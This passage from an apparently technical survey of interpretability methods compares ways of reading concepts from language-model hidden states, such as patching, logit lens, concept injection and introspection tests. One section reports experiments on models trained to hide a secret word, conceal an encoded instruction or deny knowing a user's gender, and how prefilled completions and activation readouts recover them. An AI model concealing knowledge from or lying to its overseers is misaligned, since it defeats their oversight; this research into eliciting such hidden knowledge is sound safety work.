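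They first measured whether the hidden states reflected the new order. For each day, they averaged the states at the end of prompts about it, then checked whether days close together in that order also had similar states. In Gemma-31B, the correlation with the new order was 0.87 for days and 0.81 for months. The correlation with the usual order was −0.03 for days and 0.05 for months.

This arrangement of states might still not have affected the answers, so they tested it by patching. In the example, the experimenter asks what comes one step after Monday but replaces the hidden state at "Monday" with the state for Friday. The model should answer "Sunday" if it uses the new order and "Saturday" if it has gone back to the usual one.

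David and Fomin tested all 42 ordered pairs of different days with each of two new orders. Gemma-31B gave the next day in the new order every time. When the prompt kept the usual order, the same kind of patch produced the next day in the usual order every time. In both conditions, the answer matched the competing order only about as often as chance, one in seven. A random vector of the same size also did no better than chance, so the disturbance alone can't explain the result.

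The experiment shows that the answer depends on the state at the day's name, and that the prompt determines which day counts as next. It doesn't fully show where the model applies the order, because the inserted state came from a prompt with the same rule and may already have contained the day after Friday. The result also depends on model size. Only Gemma-12B, Gemma-31B and Qwen-27B gave the full pattern at deep layers. In models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, the patch worked only at early layers, and its effect was one-sided or shallow.

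### Correct answers with the wrong picture

Braun and colleagues provide a less direct test, because they compared pictures of a concept with the model's answers instead of replacing the concept. In their experiment with questions such as which land animal is biggest, they kept only the questions that the model answered correctly. The downstream view would predict that most of the pictures for these questions show the right answer, such as an elephant, but without the wrong answers we can't tell whether the right picture is less common when the model fails.

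A stricter experiment tested whether the pictures followed the context. It used 30 pairs of descriptions, and the two descriptions in each pair ended in the same word but referred to different things. For example, a description of an elephant and a description of a tree both ended in "trunk", and the pair counted as a success only if the state at "trunk" produced an elephant for the first and a tree for the second. The four models succeeded on 2 to 8 of the 30 pairs, and only two of them did significantly better than chance. They did much better on words that already named an object, such as "seal" for the animal or the wax stamp, with 12.5 to 15 successes out of 20. A concept is therefore much harder to draw reliably when the text describes it without naming it.

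They also found many cases where the model answered correctly even though the picture was wrong. Three models often correctly answered questions about what a pronoun referred to, but a picture drawn from the pronoun's hidden state showed the correct object for only 2%, 6% and 11% of texts. On the strict view, the picture has failed as a readout. This doesn't show that the model never represented the object, since it may have resolved the pronoun at a later token.

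The researchers then trained small additions to the models so that the pronoun's state would produce the right picture. Success rates on new texts rose to between 86% and 94%. In a related test, on stories in which an event changes an object, two models also gave better written answers, although the training had used only pictures. Moving a hidden state from a trained model into the original carried over part of the improvement, so these states can influence the answers. But the training changed the models, so the later pictures are not evidence that the original models represented the objects at the pronoun.

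### Similar states and different predictions

Ambiguous words are a difficult case when identifying concepts by comparing hidden states. In *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026) studied words such as "bear", which means one thing in "The grizzly bear caught salmon" and another in "She couldn't bear the weight of her grief". They tested GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B on 156 to 167 pairs of sentences that used a word in unrelated senses, and 86 to 94 pairs that used a word in related senses, such as "mouse" for the animal and the computer device.

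At each layer, they measured how much the word's two hidden states differed in direction and used the logit lens to compare the next-word predictions from the two states. The states differed most in the middle layers and became more similar again in the late layers, but the predictions differed most in the final layers.

An invented example shows how both can happen. Let the two states be (10, 1) and (10, −1). They point in nearly the same direction, with a cosine of 0.98. Suppose the output layer ignores the first number and scores "caught" at twice the second number and "the" at minus twice the second number. The first state leads to scores of 2 and −2, and the second to −2 and 2. After the softmax, the first state gives "caught" a probability of 98%, and the second gives it 2%. The cosine is high because the states share a large first number, which the output layer ignores.

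A readout based on the similarity of late states could therefore show one concept where the model distinguishes two. Scott and colleagues also exchanged the late states between sentences and found that the predictions changed accordingly. This change is almost inevitable in the last layer, because the model computes its next-word probabilities from the state there. In one of their example pairs, "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing", the clue to the meaning comes after "bank". The two states at "bank" are therefore identical, so exchanging them can't test the claim.

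The result supports looking at behaviour, but next-word predictions are weak downstream questions. A verb is likely after "grizzly bear", whereas "couldn't bear" needs an object, so the predictions could differ because of grammar even if the model represented neither meaning clearly. Scott and colleagues included a control with reordered sentences, such as "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat", but applied it only to the distance between hidden states, not to the predictions. Asking whether the sentence mentions an animal would test the concept better.

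### Artefacts in the answers

The main objection to this view is that downstream answers also depend on a prompt, so they can contain prompt artefacts. If a probe recovers information that the model's answer gets wrong, the strict view implies that the model didn't represent that information. A critic could reply that the question caused the wrong answer.

The experiments with new orders show how large this problem can be. David and Fomin asked their two largest models for the day one to six steps ahead. When the models had to answer immediately, Gemma-31B was right 57% of the time and Qwen-27B 44%. When told to work through the order one step at a time, they scored 100% and 99%. Both models had followed the new order perfectly for a single step, so many of the wrong answers came from having to take several steps at once. An experimenter who had asked only for the day four steps ahead might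 have concluded that the model had not learned the order.

A third version of the prompt let the models reason in their own way. Qwen-27B then scored 89%, with nine wrong answers out of 84. In all nine, it reached the limit on answer length while still reasoning about whether to count from zero or one. The mistakes came from the ambiguous question and the length limit, and had nothing to do with the concept of a weekday.

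Letting the model write out its reasoning removes much of this difficulty but weakens the test, because once the model has written "Canada", it can read the name from its own text and no longer has to rely on a hidden concept. *Verbalizable Representations* removed the ten strongest lens directions at each token, except those for words the model was about to write. Accuracy on school maths problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. Experimenters therefore have to choose between a direct question, which the model may fail for other reasons, and written reasoning, which may make the hidden concept unnecessary.

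A question meant to test for a concept can also cause the model to form it. The same researchers gave Claude a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When they asked it before the passage to predict the next word, it correctly chose an adjective, but the word "adjective" did not appear in the readouts. When they instead asked for the next word's part of speech, "adjective" appeared at three positions in the same passage. A correct answer about the part of speech would therefore not show that Claude had formed the concept when asked to predict the word.

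In that experiment, the question came before the passage. Putting it afterwards avoids part of the problem, because the passage's hidden states can't depend on later tokens. An experimenter can then read the concept from those states and check whether the readout predicts the answer. But the model may form the concept only when it reaches the question. The answer will then be right even though the earlier readout correctly found nothing.

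The replacement experiments give supporters of the downstream view a better reply. The question about the capital was the same before and after the researchers replaced Canada with Australia, so its wording alone can't explain why the answer changed from "Ottawa" to "Canberra". But the replacement can introduce a different artefact by supplying a concept the model was not using, as the Concept Lens swaps may have done.

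Researchers also need access to the model's hidden states to do this. If they can see only its answers, they can run a weaker version of the test by changing the flag in the text from a maple leaf to a cedar and keeping every question the same. Any fixed preference for "Ottawa" or "dollar" would then show up as an answer that didn't change, but a model using a learned shortcut from the cedar to Beirut would still pass.

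## How far the readouts agree when the concept is known

When the concept is known, an experimenter can score each readout separately and check whether two readouts that agree are both right or both wrong. Without a known concept, if patched decoding returns "Australia" and the model's downstream answers fit Canada, the experimenter can't tell from these results alone which one is wrong.

Many studies publish only the accuracy of each readout and not which items it got right. The accuracies still limit how often both readouts can be right. If one is right on a share $a$ of the items and the other on a share $b$, the share on which both are right lies between

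$$\max(0,\; a + b - 1) \quad \text{and} \quad \min(a, b).$$

If two readouts are each 70% accurate, the share of cases that both get right could be anywhere from 40% to 70%. If their accuracies are 95% and 90%, it must be at least 85%. Published accuracies therefore put tight limits on agreement only when both readouts are good.

Researchers have set the concept in advance by describing it, redefining a word, adding a vector to the hidden states, or training a model to keep a word secret. They know which concept they intended but can't be certain that the model formed it, so a readout that misses the intended concept may still describe the model correctly.

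### Describing a concept

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, gave Llama 3 70B descriptions of objects and had it supply the words, such as "moon" for "Earth's natural satellite". Each prompt began with examples of other descriptions paired with their words. The model gave exactly the expected word for 79.5% of the descriptions with one example and 89.5% with 24, and further examples added little.

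For about one description in ten, the model found the right word with 24 examples but not with one. The extra examples may have helped it understand the task or form the concept. To investigate, the researchers measured how similar the hidden states were for each pair of concepts, and compared these similarities with those from 120 examples. The correlation was 0.80 with one example and 0.97 with 24, and naming accuracy rose almost exactly in step with it. Because the states changed along with the answers, the improvement probably didn't come only from a better grasp of the answer format.

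The examples could also mislead the model. When the only example paired the description being tested with an arbitrary symbol, the model copied the symbol. As the researchers added correct examples for other concepts, the model went back to giving the right word.

Xu and colleagues also found that the more closely a model's similarities between concepts matched those of Llama 3 70B, the better it was at naming (a correlation of 0.87) and the higher it scored on a range of language and reasoning tasks (0.83). But each model contributes only one point to these correlations, so they don't show whether a model that fails to name the moon also fails questions about the moon, which a comparison of readouts would need to establish.

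### Redefining a word

In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) used target probabilities instead of names. They told Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to interpret one word as another, then measured the probability of both words at the end of an unfinished sentence. In their example, the model must interpret "letter" as "mouse" and then continue "The cat chased the tiny gray". A model that applies the new meaning should continue with "letter".

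The experiment itself used 30 other words, including "dog", "chair" and "bank", which gave 870 ordered pairs. On average, the redefinition raised the redefined word's probability from 0% to 59% and lowered the natural word's from 18% to 2%.

The researchers had checked that each sentence led naturally to the intended word, yet without any redefinition the model gave that word 18% of the probability. A sentence can usually continue in several ways, so a low probability for the intended word is weak evidence that the model lacks the concept.

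The 59% may also overstate how well the model applied the new meaning, because mentioning a word in the instruction made it somewhat more probable even in sentences where the redefinition didn't apply. The general pattern of results was the same when the instruction told the model to change only how it interpreted the words, not how it produced them. A high probability for "letter" therefore doesn't establish that the model has changed how it interprets "letter".

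A single ordinary sentence could undo the instruction. After the model had learned that "letter" means "mouse", adding a sentence such as "The mouse eats crumbs" made "mouse" the more probable ending again. The same sentence had little effect without the redefinition. Experimenters who fix a concept by instruction should therefore measure it before adding text that uses the words in their usual sense.

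### Naming an injected concept

Researchers can also put a concept directly into the hidden states, so that the text gives no clue to it. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, recorded a Claude model's hidden state after a request such as "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average state for other words. The difference is a concept vector $v$. Lindsey then added it to the hidden states at one layer while the model processed a different prompt:

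$$h' = h + \alpha v,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the injection. The prompt explained that a researcher might inject "thoughts" and asked whether the model detected one and what it was about.

With the best injection layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. To count as a success, a response had to report an injection before mentioning the concept, name the concept correctly and remain coherent. The success rate therefore doesn't measure how often the model noticed something but gave the wrong name. In 100 trials without an injection, the model never claimed to detect one.

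*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* reports the two separately for 821 concepts and two large open models. The ranges below cover the different injection layers.

| Model | Reported an injection | Named the right concept |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 3.6–53.9% | 1.3–13.9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.3–31.7% | 0.7–12.9% |

Llama did best on both measures at layer 30, where it named the right concept in about four out of ten trials in which it reported an injection. Neither model reported an injection in the trials without one. Some reports may still reflect a general tendency to answer "yes" under injection, since Qwen also claimed to feel as though it had hands in 29% of trials at one layer and injection strength.

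Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong names, 74.8% were "apple". "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21.3%. Qwen seems to treat it as a typical word. It gave "apple" a probability of 97% when told "Name a word", but 2.4% when told "Pick a random word". Lindsey similarly found that "apple" and "elephant" were the most frequent answers from a variant of Claude Opus 4 that often reported injections when there were none.

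An answer of "apple" therefore reflects the model's prior and is weak evidence of which concept was injected. Free naming would get excellent results in an experiment that injected only "apple", which is a good reason to use many concepts.

Even the correct names didn't always come from the state that the model had formed while reading the question. In the main experiment, the researchers kept adding the vector while the model wrote its answer, which pushes the text towards the concept. When they stopped at the end of the question, Qwen reported injections about as often as before, but it mentioned the concept much less often if the injection was at layer 50 or later. For injections at layers 20 to 40, the difference in mentions was not significant. Correct names also came later in the answer than "apple" and other wrong guesses, which appeared after about 12 words. Correct names took about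 15 words for injections at layer 20 and 43 words at layer 35.

In another experiment, the researchers replaced the model's "Ok" before the question with the name of the concept, such as "Bread." For Qwen, this increased correct naming of the concept by up to 17.7 percentage points and detection of the injection by up to 11.4. The researchers conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual without identifying what it is.

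### Choosing an injected concept from a list

*Latent Introspection* tested whether Qwen2.5-Coder-32B could pick an injected concept from a list, instead of naming it freely. The researchers injected one of nine concepts while the model processed the first exchange of a conversation, and removed the vector before asking the question. The model then had to answer with a number from a list of the nine concepts plus "no injection", and the researchers shuffled the list between trials. A lingering tendency to write "bread" would not directly help the model, because the correct answer is a digit that changes with the order of the list.

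They measured success by mutual information, which is the amount that the answer reveals about the injected concept. If $P(i,j)$ is the probability that the researchers inject concept $i$ and the model chooses concept $j$, then

$$I = \sum_{i,j} P(i,j) \log_2 \frac{P(i,j)}{P(i)\,P(j)}.$$

If the choice is independent of the injection, $P(i,j)$ equals $P(i)P(j)$, so every logarithm is zero and the total is zero. If the model always identifies nine equally frequent concepts correctly, the total is $\log_2 9 = 3.17$ bits.

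Mutual information differs from accuracy. Suppose the researchers inject "cats" or "bread" equally often. A model that is right 75% of the time for both provides only 0.19 bits of a possible 1. A model that always answers "bread" for cats and "cats" for bread is never right, but it provides the full bit because anyone who knew about the swap could work out the injected concept.

The best condition in the study gave 1.66 bits. For comparison, a model that sorted the nine concepts into three groups of three, and always gave the same answer to every concept in a group, would provide $\log_2 3 = 1.58$ bits but be right at most a third of the time.

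The result also depended heavily on the prompt. The 24 conditions combined four descriptions of the injection with six choices of background text, including none. A poetic description that mentioned no mechanism gave 1.21 to 1.66 bits. An accurate description gave 0.61 bits without a background text and 1.05 bits with one that explained how a model might access its earlier states. The best results for two larger models were lower, at 0.92 bits for Llama 3.3 70B and 1.19 bits for Qwen2.5 72B.

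The researchers give a full breakdown by concept for the 1.05-bit condition. The last column shows how often the model chose each concept on average, regardless of which one they had injected.

| Concept | Chosen when injected | Chosen on average |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 99.7% | 43.0% |
| Truth | 95.6% | 32.1% |
| Love | 38.9% | 4.8% |
| Music | 11.8% | 6.3% |
| Fear | 10.2% | 1.6% |
| Death | 5.9% | 10.7% |
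| Creativity | 4.2% | 1.2% |
| Cats | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Bread | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The average accuracy in this table is 30%, compared with 11% for guessing, which corresponds to a kappa of 0.21. "Programming" and "truth" together account for 75% of all choices, so giving the model a list to choose from doesn't prevent default answers. The near-perfect score for "programming" therefore looks less impressive, and the model's specialisation in code may contribute to it. The result for "love" is stronger than it looks at 38.9%, because the model chose "love" eight times as often when it was the injected concept as it did on average.

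The results for individual concepts also changed with the prompt. The model identified "death" 89% of the time in the best condition, compared with 6% here. It did badly on "cats" and "bread" in both.

All of these figures come from applying the logit lens to the digits at layer 62 of 64 in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and layer 78 of 80 in the two larger models, not from the models' final output. In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the information about the concept dropped sharply in the last two layers. The 1.66 bits therefore measure the information in a hidden state scored against a fixed list, and the model's actual answers would contain less.

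### Why the two results can't be compared directly

These studies do not establish that models can choose an injected concept more reliably than they can name it, because they used different models, concepts and injection methods. Only the naming experiments kept the vector in place while the model answered. They also scored the words the model wrote, whereas the choice experiments scored the probabilities of digits at an intermediate layer. A fair test would keep the model, concepts and injection method the same and change only the question.

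Lindsey came close to this with another experiment. Claude read an unrelated sentence while Lindsey injected a concept, then said which word came to mind. Another model compared this word with a list containing the injected concept and nine random words, and picked the closest. Guessing would give 10%, and every Claude model did well above chance on the combined task of naming the concept and repeating the sentence correctly. Claude could name any word, but the scoring turned its answer into a choice among ten. If the same answers were also scored by exact match, any difference between the two scores would come only from the scoring rule.

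*Emergent Introspection* objects to the multiple-choice result on the grounds that the injected vector may continue to affect the model without the model recognising it, and *Latent Introspection* accepts this limit. The objection matters for claims about introspection but much less for a concept readout, which only has to identify the concept that is present. The multiple-choice study found the most information about the concept in conditions where the model's yes-or-no reports of an injection were no better than chance, but in the free-naming study the models often reported an injection and couldn't name it. Success in detecting an injection is therefore poor evidence of success in identifying it, and vice versa.

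### Two readouts of the same trial

Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, compared two readouts on the same trials, although they asked for a location rather than a concept. They gave OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, added a vector to the hidden states of one and asked the model which sentence they had altered. The first readout was the number the model scored highest. The second was the output of a linear probe trained to predict the sentence number from the hidden state just before the answer.

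| Stage of training | Probe | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

Early in training, the model answered at chance while the probe was almost always right. In the released model, both were right on at least 88.7% of the trials. How closely the two readouts agree therefore depends on when in training researchers test the model.

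Agreement also depended on the layer at which they added the vector. These figures are for the first layer. When they added it at layer 6 of the released model, the model's accuracy fell to 37.7%.

Rubin and colleagues then applied the probe to an untrained network with random weights. The probe was still right 37.2% of the time, compared with 11.3% when they shuffled the labels. This network can't have learned to represent which sentence someone altered, but the vector leaves a trace that a probe with 288 labelled examples can detect. When a probe is right and the model's answer is wrong, the probe may therefore have found information that the model never learned to use.

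### Recovering a secret word

Secret-word experiments provide the widest comparison of readouts. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B to play a guessing game, each giving hints about one word without saying it or confirming a correct guess. The word never appeared in the training conversations, so each copy had to infer it from the hints.

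The researchers then tried to recover the 20 words. They asked each model directly, and also started its answer with "My secret word is" and let it complete the sentence. They applied the logit lens to layer 32 while the model gave hints, and averaged each token's probability over the whole response. They used a sparse autoencoder to find the most active features in the same layer. Finally, they gave the hints to a second model and had it guess the word.

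| Method | Correct per attempt | Words found in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 0.0% | 0% |
| Completion, before the game | 2.0% | 15% |
| Completion, after three turns | 57.5% | 70% |
| Second model guesses from hints | 54.5% | 95% |
| Logit lens, top word | 16.5% | 35% |
| Logit lens, top five words | 35.0% | 75% |
| Sparse autoencoder, top feature | 12.0% | 35% |
| Sparse autoencoder, top five features | 35.0% | 55% |

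Asking a model to identify the word in a one-word answer never succeeded, while having the same model complete a sentence after a few turns of the game produced the word more than half the time. This is most likely because training had taught the models to refuse the direct question. We shouldn't expect such a large gap for an ordinary text about a spider, since the model hasn't been trained to conceal that concept.

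The hints count as downstream answers because good hints depend on the word. The second model identified 19 of the 20 words from the hints at least once, so nearly all the models had learned something specific to their word. Because the models were trained on hints, a model could perhaps have learned to produce them without forming the concept. That is less likely for the words that could be read with the logit lens.

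Over ten attempts, the second model found 19 words and the logit lens's top five included 15, so by the limits given at the start of this section, both found at least 14 of the same words. On single attempts with one guess, the second model was right 54.5% of the time and the logit lens 16.5%, so both could have been right on anywhere from 0% to 16.5% of attempts. The higher agreement over ten attempts is partly a result of generous scoring, because five words in each of ten attempts give the logit lens up to 50 chances to include the right one.

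*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) later extended the comparison to two other secrets. In one, the model followed an encoded instruction in the prompt but would not reveal the instruction. In the other, the model behaved as though it knew the user's gender but denied knowing it when asked.

Before testing any readout, the researchers checked that the models used their secrets. For gender, they asked two-choice questions whose correct answer depended on whether the user was male or female. The trained models did far better than the original model, and about as well as the original model did when its prompt contained the secret. The readouts could therefore be compared with behaviour that didn't depend on the model stating the secret.

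The researchers gave each readout's output to a smaller language model, which had to guess the secret. The most successful methods used only text from the model being studied, which either completed a prepared answer or continued the conversation as the user. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders also improved the guesses, but by less. The scores depend on the guessing model as well as the readout, since a small model may fail to interpret good evidence in a list of tokens from the logit lens.

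Karvonen and colleagues tested their activation oracles on the same three kinds of secret. For the secret word, they gave the oracle a hidden state from the point where the model's reply begins and asked it what the word was. The oracles beat every other method that used hidden states in all three tests. They also beat every method of any kind in two, but prompting alone worked better for the encoded instruction. Because a better decoder reversed the earlier advantage of text-based methods in two of the three cases, that advantage did not come from a general limit on what can be read from hidden states.

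### Which readouts researchers have compared

The table lists the possible pairs of readouts, including each readout's comparison with downstream answers. A comparison counts as direct only if both methods tried to identify the same unnamed concept in the same items.

| Pair | Direct comparison |
|---|---|
| One-word identification and forced choice | None. Schiekiera and colleagues compared free and listed responses, but to nouns that the prompt named |
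| One-word identification and target log-probability | Partial. Cywiński and colleagues compared direct questions with sentence completion, but not the probability of each name |
| One-word identification and patched decoding | Pepper and colleagues decoded the missing links in 500 questions, all of which the model could name |
| Forced choice and target log-probability | None for concepts, though several studies compare them for grammar |
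| Forced choice and patched decoding | None. Rubin and colleagues compared a choice with a probe, for a location |
| Target log-probability and patched decoding | None. Concept Lens compared the probability of generating a name with a score from the hidden state |
| One-word identification and downstream answers | *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* asked for a country's name and its capital after changing the hidden state |
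| Forced choice and downstream answers | None |
| Target log-probability and downstream answers | None |
| Patched decoding and downstream answers | Pepper and colleagues, for the same 500 questions, all of which the model answered correctly |

Pepper and colleagues make the most direct comparison, but they use only questions that the model answers correctly and whose links it can all name. Their comparison therefore can't show whether patched decoding also fails when the model does, or whether it sometimes recovers the right concept when the model answers incorrectly. Testing this would require keeping the questions that the model gets wrong.

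Concept Lens comes closest to separating free naming from choice, because it ranked the same hidden states with and without the correct name among the candidates. But the researchers gave the names to their own scoring method rather than asking the model to choose among them.

None of the studies in the table ran all four readouts and a set of downstream questions on the same items. The secret-word experiments come closest, with direct questions, completions, hidden states and hints for the same 20 words. Asking each model to choose from a list of those words would add a forced choice, though models trained never to confirm a correct guess might avoid the right answer because of that training.

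## Whether a disagreement comes from the prompt or from the model

When the concept is known, an experimenter can tell which of two conflicting readouts is wrong but not why. Gong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful-Patchscopes*, studied an error that probably comes from the decoding step. They gave a model the source prompt "Here is a purple broccoli" and copied the hidden state at "broccoli" into the position of "x" in a decoding prompt, "The color of x is green or purple?" The model answered "green", the colour it usually associates with broccoli, even though the source prompt described the broccoli as purple and the decoding prompt listed purple as an option.

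### How often the usual answer wins

For the colour questions, Gong and colleagues looked up the two colours that occurred most often with each of 1,146 nouns in a large sample of web text. The source prompt always gave the less common of the two. They tested Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 4B. They first asked each model about every noun without a source prompt, once with the more common colour listed first and once with it second. A noun counted as biased if the model chose the more common colour both times. Llama 2 had 166 biased nouns, and the other models had 344 to 516 each. Smaller sets of questions covered gender, culture and age, such as whether the model associates an occupation with young or old people.

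A patched answer counted as faithful if it matched the source prompt. Faithfulness on the colour questions was 11.84% to 28.47% lower for the biased nouns than for the others, depending on the model, and 18.84% lower on average.

The other nouns are an imperfect comparison, however, because they include some for which a model chose whichever colour came first. The researchers asked every patched question in both orders and averaged the results, so a model that was unaffected by the patch and always chose the first colour would score 50%. For nouns where the model already preferred the less common colour, it could score higher without using the patch. Part of the fall may therefore come from how the researchers divided the nouns.

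Word frequency is also a poor predictor of which nouns are biased. If we pick one biased and one unbiased noun at random, the more common colour's lead in frequency is larger for the biased noun only 58% to 62% of the time, so an experimenter has to measure the model's usual answer directly.

### Subtracting the usual answer

Gong and colleagues' correction, called BALOR, does this with a second prompt that contains the noun instead of a patched state: "The color of broccoli is green or purple?" Let $\ell$ be the model's scores for the possible next tokens with the patch, before the softmax, and $\ell^*$ the scores for this unpatched prompt. The unpatched scores reflect only what the model associates with broccoli, so the difference $\ell - \ell^*$ is an estimate of what the patch contributed. The correction adds this difference to the patched scores again, with a strength $\alpha$:

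$$\ell + \alpha(\ell - \ell^*) = (1+\alpha)\,\ell - \alpha\,\ell^*.$$

The softmax then gives the corrected probabilities:

$$p = \text{softmax}\left[(1+\alpha)\,\ell - \alpha\,\ell^*\right].$$

This is the neutral-text correction for log-probabilities with an adjustable strength. At $\alpha = 0$ the result is ordinary patched decoding, and with a very large $\alpha$ the ranking depends almost entirely on the gain over the baseline. The table shows an invented example with $\alpha = 1$.

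| Scores | Green | Purple | Purple minus green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patched | 4 | 3 | −1 |
| Unpatched | 4.5 | 1.5 | −3 |
| Corrected | 2 × 4 − 4.5 = 3.5 | 2 × 3 − 1.5 = 4.5 | 1 |

The patch moved the difference between the colours from −3 to −1, a change of 2 in favour of purple. The correction adds $\alpha$ times this change, so the corrected difference is $-1 + 2\alpha$, and "purple" wins whenever $\alpha$ is above 0.5. If these colours are the only two options, a correction with $\alpha = 1$ raises the probability of "purple" from 27% to 73%.

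The next table shows how often the models gave the source prompt's colour for the biased nouns. Gong and colleagues also used a decoding prompt without a list. This prompt gave the colours of a few other nouns and then ended with "the color of x is".

| Model | List | List, corrected | No list | No list, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 37.1% | 49.4% | 5.4% | 52.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 39.1% | 71.7% | 14.2% | 69.8% |
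| Llama 3 8B | 23.4% | 56.4% | 11.0% | 47.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | 48.2% | 73.5% | 18.4% | 68.9% |

Across all four kinds of question, the correction improved every result obtained without a list and 15 of the 16 obtained with one. These figures are for the version the researchers recommend, which adds each generated token to both prompts. If the model continues each prompt separately, the texts diverge and the subtraction also includes differences between them.

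### When the correction goes too far

The gains show that the correction moves answers away from the usual colour, which was always the wrong answer in this test. A method that simply rejected whatever the model preferred would have scored 100%. Testing whether the correction recovers the colour in the hidden state also requires source prompts in which the usual colour is the right answer, such as "Here is a green broccoli".

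Suppose the patched scores for this prompt are 4.2 for green and 2.0 for purple, while the unpatched scores are still 4.5 and 1.5. Green scores higher in both cases, by 2.2 with patching and by 3 without it. The gap may be smaller with patching only because a copied state identifies broccoli less clearly than the word itself does, but the correction treats the difference of 0.8 as evidence for purple. The corrected score for purple minus that for green is $-2.2 + 0.8\alpha$, so purple scores higher when $\alpha$ is above 2.75. Gong and colleagues tested values of $\alpha$ up to 4.

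The same weakening could explain some of their gains, since it would also favour "purple" when the source prompt contains that word. A better baseline would be a patch from "Here is a broccoli", because the two patched states would then differ only in whether the source prompt included a colour.

Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, analysed the same formula in another setting, where a model answers a question with and without a retrieved passage. Let $d_0$ be the log-odds of the right answer over a wrong one without the passage, and $d_1$ the log-odds with it. The correction reverses the model's preference when

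$$1 + \alpha = \frac{d_0}{d_0 - d_1}.$$

For the green broccoli, this gives 3 / (3 − 2.2) = 3.75, or $\alpha = 2.75$ as before. If the passage is wrong and the model's own knowledge is right, any positive $\alpha$ makes the error worse. In a concept readout, a patch that fails or comes from the wrong token is the equivalent of a wrong passage.

Jiang and colleagues therefore adjust the correction for each generated token. If the model is more confident with the passage than without it, their method shifts the probabilities further in the direction of the passage. Otherwise it keeps them between the model's probabilities with the passage and those without it. Where the passage was wrong and the model had known the answer, exact-match scores rose from below 6 to between 16 and 33, so most of those answers were still wrong.

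*AdaCAD* (2024) sets $\alpha$ to the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. In the invented examples, $\alpha$ would be less than 0.01 for the green broccoli, which avoids the overcorrection, but only about 0.07 for the purple broccoli, far below the 0.5 needed to correct the answer. An experimenter would do better to choose $\alpha$ using some nouns with their usual colour, some with an unusual colour and some with no colour, and then test it on different nouns.

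### Other artefacts and their controls

**Option order.** Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked models whether a human or an AI had written various German texts. For short chat messages, the base version of OLMo 2 7B answered "AI" 89% of the time with one order of the two options and 0% with the other. The control is to use both orders and average the score for "AI", which is its log-probability minus that of "human". Suppose a text adds 0.5 to this score, and the order adds 2 in one version and subtracts 2 in the other. The two scores are 2.5 and −1.5, which average to 0.5, so the effect of the order cancels. Counting the answers instead would give one "AI" and one "human" and lose the evidence from the text.

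Averaging the results for different orders can also hide the problem. The 49.4% for Llama 2 in the colour table is almost exactly what a model would score by always choosing the first colour. Experimenters should therefore report the result for each order as well as the average.

If the options have labels such as A, B, C and D, the model may favour one label. Gong and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models tended to choose option A. Four versions of the list are enough to put each of four candidate concepts under each label once. To separate the effect of the label from the effect of its position, some versions should also list the labels in a different order, for example with B before A.

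A baseline without the text or the patch can reveal a general default word, such as "apple" in the injection experiments. But "green" for broccoli is a default for one noun and would not show up in a baseline measured with another noun, so each item needs its own baseline.

**Wording.** The multiple-choice study of injected concepts found large differences between 24 prompt conditions. Gong and colleagues tried to stop models from relying on what they already knew by instructing them to use only evidence from the input. On the gender questions with a list, faithfulness rose from 0% to 50% for Llama 3 8B but fell from 34.8% to 8.7% for Qwen3 4B. Llama may again have reached 50% only because it had started to choose by position. It is safer to write several versions of the question in advance and report the results for all of them.

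**Choosing the best layer.** Suppose a model's hidden states contain no information about the answer, and an experimenter tests 40 questions with two options each at 32 layers. If the errors at different layers are independent, the best layer will be right about 66% of the time on average. Neighbouring layers tend to make similar errors, which brings this figure closer to 50% but not all the way. The experimenter should choose the layer on one set of questions and report its accuracy on another.

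In a study of redefined words, *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, Wang (2026) compared the effect of copying hidden states at three positions in a prompt with the effect of copying them at only two. In one model, the advantage of including the third position was 0.36 on the same items used to choose the layer. When Wang repeatedly chose the layer on some of the items and tested it on the rest, the average advantage fell to 0.19. Both figures are uncertain because there were only 14 items for this model.

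### Separating the answer format from the place of reading

These controls remove particular artefacts, but forced choice and patched decoding still differ in both answer format and place of reading. A crossed design tests every combination, with wording that is as similar as possible:

| Place of reading | Free naming | Choice from a list |
|---|---|---|
| Model's output | "Here is a purple broccoli. The color of the broccoli is" | "Here is a purple broccoli. The color of the broccoli is green or purple?" |
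| Hidden state | "The color of x is" | "The color of x is green or purple?" |

Gong and colleagues' colour results cover the lower row. The same kind of hidden state gave the right colour in 23% to 48% of cases with a list and 5% to 18% without one. They attribute the difference to the larger number of possible answers, but their free-naming prompt also contained examples, so more than the format changed. They didn't report results for the upper row, which would show whether the models also do worse without a list when they can still see the source prompt.

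Suppose the four combinations gave these results:

| Place of reading | Free naming | Choice from a list |
|---|---|---|
| Model's output | 90% | 96% |
| Hidden state | 30% | 80% |

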